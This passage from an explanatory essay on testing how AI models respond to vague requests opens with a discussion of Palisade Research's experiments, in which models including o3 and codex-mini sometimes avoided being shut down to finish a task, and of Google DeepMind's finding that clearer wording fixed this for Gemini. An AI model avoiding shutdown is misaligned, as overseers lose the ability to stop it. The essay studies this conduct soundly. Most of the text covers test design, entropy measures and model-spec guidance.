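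The wording that stated the priority also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes misunderstood what complying involved. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore can't be credited to the stated priority alone. Gemini's misunderstanding is also good evidence that the earlier instruction was unclear in at least one respect.

Palisade's researchers replied that some models they tested still showed the behaviour even when an instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. They also said that they had never attributed it to a wish to survive, and that a drive to complete the task was a large part of the explanation. The two groups therefore agree more about motives than the titles of their posts suggest. They disagree more about how far clearer instructions solve the problem. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its own setting and found that they worked less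 well than its own wording, so instructions that are all described as clear can have quite different effects.

A commenter on Palisade's post reduced the rate of shutdown avoidance further by describing the exercise as a graded task in which a model earns points for allowing the shutdown. With this wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs each, and codex-mini in one of 100. The commenter had refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so their low rates are less surprising than o3's.

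None of this proves that the models had misread the original instructions. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model might understand an instruction but give it too little weight against finishing the task. More forceful wording would then raise compliance by adding weight, just as it would by removing a misunderstanding, so compliance rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

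The wording of the instructions is more useful for inferring intentions. A model that receives no instruction about shutdown can't disobey one. An order to allow shutdown that doesn't mention the unfinished problems conflicts with the task, and a reasonable reader could give priority to either. Adding "even if you have not completed the task" resolves the conflict, so unclear priority is a poor explanation for codex-mini's 47%. Unclear priority fits Gemini's results much better, so a single verdict for all the models would be wrong about some of them.

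Palisade Research acknowledges in *Help keep AI under human control* that behavioural research mostly shows that a model can do something under certain conditions, and shows less about when and why it does. Palisade plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically.

Two additions to those variations would better show whether the model is misreading the instructions. People could read each instruction and say what it requires if the shutdown comes before the problems are finished. If nearly all of them agree, the wording is clear by ordinary standards. The experimenter could also let the model ask which instruction takes priority, and record how often it does. A model that finds the conflict unclear should ask when the priority is unstated and stop asking once it is stated. If the model never asks and still doesn't comply with the clearest wording, unclear instructions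 become a much weaker explanation.

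## How to build a graded test

People could argue over the shutdown tests partly because nobody had measured how unclear each instruction was. A graded test needs that measure first, because the order and spacing of its levels determine the shape of the response curve.

### Ways to order the levels

The simplest measure is the number of details removed. It takes little judgment to apply, but it counts leaving out the length of Daniel's email the same as leaving out its purpose. Counting the reasonable readings of the request better reflects the listener's problem of working out what was meant, but it gives a far-fetched reading the same weight as an obvious one.

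Entropy takes the probability of each reading into account. If reading i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Two equally likely readings of a request have an uncertainty of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. If one reading has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, the uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits.

| Probabilities of the readings | Number of readings | Entropy | Chance that the likeliest reading is wrong |
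|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 2 | 1.00 bits | 50% |
| 90%, 10% | 2 | 0.47 bits | 10% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 3 | 1.16 bits | 30% |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4 | 0.24 bits | 3% |

The request with four readings is the clearest of these. The order of the requests also differs between the last two columns. The request with three readings has more entropy than the even split, but a model that picks the most likely reading will be wrong about it less often. Entropy measures roughly how much the user would have to add to settle the meaning, while the chance of error measures how risky it is to guess. To predict when a model should ask, an experimenter would also have to weight each error by the loss it causes.

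The probabilities can come from asking people what they think the sender wants. This is better than asking them to rate how clear the request is, which works poorly if they overlook gaps, as most readers of the company-accounts questions in FinInteract did. If 45 of 50 people say that Daniel wants a repair, the estimate is 90%, or 0.47 bits. But the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 98%, or from 0.68 to 0.14 bits, so 50 people are too few to separate two levels that lie close together.

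Counting their choices can also miss less common readings. If everyone picks the most likely reading, all 50 may choose a repair even though one sender in ten wants something else. Asking each person to divide 100 points among the readings avoids this, but it still measures what readers expect, not what senders mean. Query logs that include later rewordings come closer to measuring what senders mean, but they seldom contain the same request from enough people to estimate a probability.

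### Simulating what users might mean

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, estimate the probabilities with a language model. Their method, Intent-Sim, has four steps:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarification question.
2. The same model plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups the answers that mean the same.
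4. The share of answers in each group serves as its probability, and the entropy of those shares is the uncertainty score.

One of their examples is a request to translate "There, on the trunk" into French. The model asks what type of trunk the user means. In 60% of the simulated answers it is part of a car, and in 40% it is a large box or suitcase, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the answers concern awards she won and 20% concern nominations, which gives 0.72 bits.

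Zhang and Choi wanted to find the requests that a model gets wrong on its own but right after clarification. It would be simpler to have the model answer the original request several times and measure how much its answers vary, but answers also vary when the model doesn't know the facts, and asking the user can't fix that.

The Intent-Sim paper tested its method on ambiguous questions, translations and pairs of sentences whose logical relation the model had to judge. A method's score was the probability that it gave a higher uncertainty rating to a request that clarification would help than to one that it wouldn't, so random ratings would score 0.5. Intent-Sim beat three other methods in four of six combinations of task and model, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. Its best score was 0.628, with GPT-3 on AmbigQA, where measuring the variation in the answers scored 0.625. The theoretical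 advantage of simulating intentions therefore made little practical difference there. GPT-3 and Llama 2, the models tested, are several generations old, and current models may be better at simulating what users intend.

This method of ordering levels can miss ways in which a request is unclear. A reading with a 10% probability will be missing from a set of ten answers 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and Zhang and Choi's settings favour likely answers, which makes rare readings rarer still. The simulated answers also address only the one question the model asks, so if it asks Daniel which Friday he means, they won't reveal any doubt about why he is writing. If the tested model's own estimates set the scale, a reading it never generates adds nothing to the measured uncertainty, and the request counts as clear because the model missed the gap. A different model should produce the estimates, and people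 should check at least some of them.

### When levels are only ranks

Removing one more detail from the request at each level orders the levels by how much the request specifies, but the steps between them may be unequal. An experimenter can still report that a model starts asking between Levels 3 and 4, but the slope of a curve fitted to the levels has no clear meaning. Level 3 of one task may also be as vague as Level 5 of another.

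Removing a detail can even lower the entropy. Suppose Daniel's request in the earlier example included a weak hint that he wants to replace the tap. Removing the hint would change the probabilities of the three readings from about 58%, 33% and 8% to 70%, 20% and 10%, lowering the entropy from 1.28 to 1.16 bits.

Distances between levels are meaningful only if the probabilities are good enough to place each variant on a scale of entropy or expected regret. One sensible check is to estimate the probabilities twice, once from people and once from a model. If both sets of estimates put the variants in the same order but at different distances, the levels show only rank. If the order differs too, the experimenter should rewrite the variants.

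### Which details to remove first

The removals should be nested, meaning that each level lacks everything the previous level lacked plus one more detail. But a single fixed order can't separate the effect of the number of missing details from the effect of losing the purpose. Using two orders can. Suppose the complete request gives a date, says who pays, identifies the tap and states the purpose:

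| Level | Missing in half of the tasks | Missing in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Date | Purpose |
| 3 | Date, who pays | Purpose, which tap |
| 4 | Date, who pays, which tap | Purpose, which tap, who pays |
| 5 | All four | All four |

If models ask much more often starting at Level 5 in the first order and at Level 2 in the second, the missing purpose is the trigger. If the increase starts at the same level in both orders, the number of missing details is the better explanation.

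### Controls for wording, stakes and meaning

Shorter requests may prompt questions simply because they are short. To test this, the experimenter can write two complete versions of the request, one with an unneeded detail, such as how long Daniel has lived in the flat, and one without it. Both contain all the information needed to help Daniel, so any increase in asking is a reaction to length or wording. The experimenter can also replace each removed detail with an irrelevant one of similar length, though a stray remark about the colour of the tiles may look like a clue. The tone should also stay the same, because a curt request can suggest that the user doesn't want questions.

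Heavily edited requests can also sound unnatural. Zhang and Choi found that Llama 2 13B got 45.2% of AmbigQA questions right when given a version rewritten to specify the meaning, and 50.9% when given the original followed by a clarification question and its answer. They attribute the difference to unnatural wording in the rewrites, which changed as few words as possible. GPT-3 did equally well with both, so the problem doesn't affect every model. An experimenter who starts with a natural, complete request could have the same problem with the vaguer versions, and should ask people which ones sound odd.

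The stakes should vary while the request stays the same. The model's email tool could save a draft for Daniel to read in one condition and send the email immediately in the other. This avoids the problem in UnderSpecBench, where hints of a live system coincided with vaguer intent.

People should then read each variant without seeing the complete request. They first say what they would do, then whether anything is missing, because asking about missing information first would alert them to the gap. If hardly anyone sees the gap even when asked, a model's failure to mention it is weak evidence about its judgment. If nearly everyone would carry out the request as worded and consider the job finished, the variant has become a different task. Pu and colleagues screened LHAW for such cases after agents had attempted the variants, but screening with human readers first doesn't depend on how capable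 the agents are.

### Coding mixed responses

A response can contain a draft, an assumption and a question at once, so the coder should record each separately, then combine them using a rule fixed before the test begins.

| Response to "Write to my landlord about the kitchen tap" | Draft | Stated assumption | Several readings | Relevant question | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repair request, then "Let me know if you'd like any changes" | Yes | No | No | No | Silent assumption |
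| A repair request, then "Do you want a repair or a replacement?" | Yes | No | No | Yes | Answer and question |
| A repair request with a note that it assumes the tap needs fixing | Yes | Yes | No | No | Stated assumption |
| One draft about a repair and one about a replacement | Yes | No | Yes | No | Hedge |
| "What's wrong with the tap?" | No | No | No | Yes | Question |

The first response ends with an offer that would fit any email, so it doesn't count as clarification. For agents, the coder also needs to record whether the action or the question came first. If the agent sends a repair request and then asks whether Daniel wanted one, the question comes too late to prevent the mistake, so the run is coded as an assumption.

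A language model can apply these labels to thousands of responses, but its errors distort the curve. Suppose an automated judge correctly identifies 90% of responses that contain a relevant question and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the tested model asks in 10% of runs at Level 2 and 80% at Level 5, the measured rates will be 13.5% and 73%. The rise shrinks from 70 points to 59.5, so the model appears less sensitive to underspecification than it is.

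To estimate these error rates, two people should label a sample of responses from every level without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should include many of the rare kinds of response, because if only 5% contain a question, a judge that never finds one still agrees with people 95% of the time. The judge shouldn't be told the level, which may bias it toward finding questions in responses to vague requests. It can read the complete request and the response, and a second step can match each question to the missing detail.

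### Checking the simulated user

Testing a model's first response doesn't require a simulated user, but measuring whether its questions help does. The simulated user can then give away too much or too little. It gives away too much if the model asks how long the email should be and the simulated user replies that Daniel is free on 12 June. It gives away too little if the model asks when the plumber should come and the simulated user replies that Daniel doesn't know, because his notes include when he is home but not a time for the plumber.

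*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* reports that researchers have often steered the simulated user towards the final solution with hints or intermediate reasoning steps. Its own simulated user reveals only the preferences needed to settle the query. That reduces leaks, but a model could still collect every missing detail by asking "Is there anything else I should know?" if the simulated user answers fully. The experimenter has to decide whether Daniel would. A real Daniel might just say no, since he already thought his request was clear.

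A short trial run can catch both faults. For each variant, the experimenter asks the simulated user one precise question about each missing detail, one general question and one irrelevant question, then compares the facts the simulated user reveals with the facts requested. Running the same comparison on the real test conversations shows how often a model succeeded because the simulated user gave it a detail it never asked for.

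### How many runs are enough

A test might have 60 tasks, five levels of underspecification, two severities of mistake and three runs of each combination. That makes 60 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 1,800 runs per model, or 180 for each combination of level and severity.

If the model asks in half of those 180 runs, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) depends on how similar the repeated runs of each task are. If all the runs are independent, it is √(0.25 / 180), or 3.7 percentage points. If the model does the same thing in all three runs of every task, the repeats add no information, and the standard error is √(0.25 / 60), or 6.5 points. The actual standard error will usually be between these two values, so a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 7 to 13 points either way.

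This is precise enough to detect a jump of 40 points but not a difference of three points, such as the one between low and high possible damage for Haiku in UnderSpecBench. Adding tasks would improve precision more than adding runs per task. If the correlation between runs of a task is 0.5, the standard error is 5.3 points. Tripling either number brings the total to 5,400 runs, but tripling the runs per task lowers the standard error to 4.8 points, while tripling the tasks lowers it to 3.0.

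Repeated runs of the same task are needed to show whether a model switches abruptly on that task or shifts gradually. Three runs are too few, because the rate for a single task can then only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Ten tasks with 20 runs at each of five levels would take another 1,000 runs at one cost setting, and each task's rate at each level would still have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.

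The analysis should treat the kinds of response as alternatives. A multinomial logistic model does this by comparing each kind, k, with a plain answer:

log(P(k) / P(plain answer)) = β(k, level, cost) + u(k, task)

The β terms give the average tendency at each level and cost, and the u terms let some tasks draw more questions or hedges than others. The u terms can also vary by level, since a missing date matters more in some tasks than in others. Because β has a separate value at each level, the effect of each step can differ in size or direction, so the fit can represent a rate of asking that peaks and then falls, as Ji and colleagues found for intent. If the tested model never asks at Level 1, an ordinary fit gives no finite estimate for that level. A Bayesian version that treats extreme values as unlikely avoids this.

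An ordinal logistic model is simpler and needs fewer runs, but it requires the responses to have an order, such as silent assumption, stated assumption, question. Hedging has no obvious place in that order. The usual version also assumes that a change in the level of underspecification or the stakes shifts the odds equally at every step, which would be wrong if higher stakes turned silent assumptions into stated ones without producing more questions.

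### Who decides how often a model should ask

A response curve describes what a model does, but grading the model also requires deciding what it should do at each level and cost. Developers publish some guidance on this, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version, as outlined in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included the principle "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which context can override without an explicit instruction.

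OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed. He adds that it should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. But OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

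KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should disclose its assumption or ask instead of silently deciding when a matter is unclear or sensitive or an action is costly. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. These two cases would make a good matched pair because the user's instruction stays the same and only a fact the agent discovers is different.

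In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting for a person, such as making its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before a destructive action, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worthwhile.

Both companies therefore want fewer silent assumptions and more caution when a mistake is hard to undo. A test can check for that caution by keeping the gap in the request the same and changing how easily a mistake can be undone. A model should ask more often when its email tool sends at once than when it saves a draft. But neither company's guidance specifies how often a model should ask, and it settles the easy cases better than the hard ones. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples because several considerations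 point to the same answer, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants when the considerations conflict. Changed bank details are an easy case, because hardly anyone would want the agent to pay without asking. "Next Friday" in a draft email is harder, because a stated assumption and a question are both defensible.

The Spec also allows different curves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A test should therefore measure the model's default curve, then add an instruction such as "only interrupt me if you can't continue" and check whether the curve moves as it should.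 OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so the default curve may differ from the one the company intends.

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on writing model specs. A test builder who adopts one developer's preferences would favour models trained to follow them. It is safer to mark responses right or wrong only where nearly all human judges agree, mostly on the clearest requests and those with the most serious gaps. Responses to the levels in between can be reported without a grade.

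Zhang and Choi measure how much answers improve when each method can clarify 10%, 20% or 30% of requests, so they don't have to choose a single rate. On AmbigQA, clarifying the 30% of questions that Intent-Sim ranked as most uncertain gave GPT-3 49% of the improvement it would have got from clarifying all of them, compared with 30% for a random choice. Someone who dislikes interruptions can compare models at 10%, and someone whose agent pays invoices can compare them at 20% or 30%.
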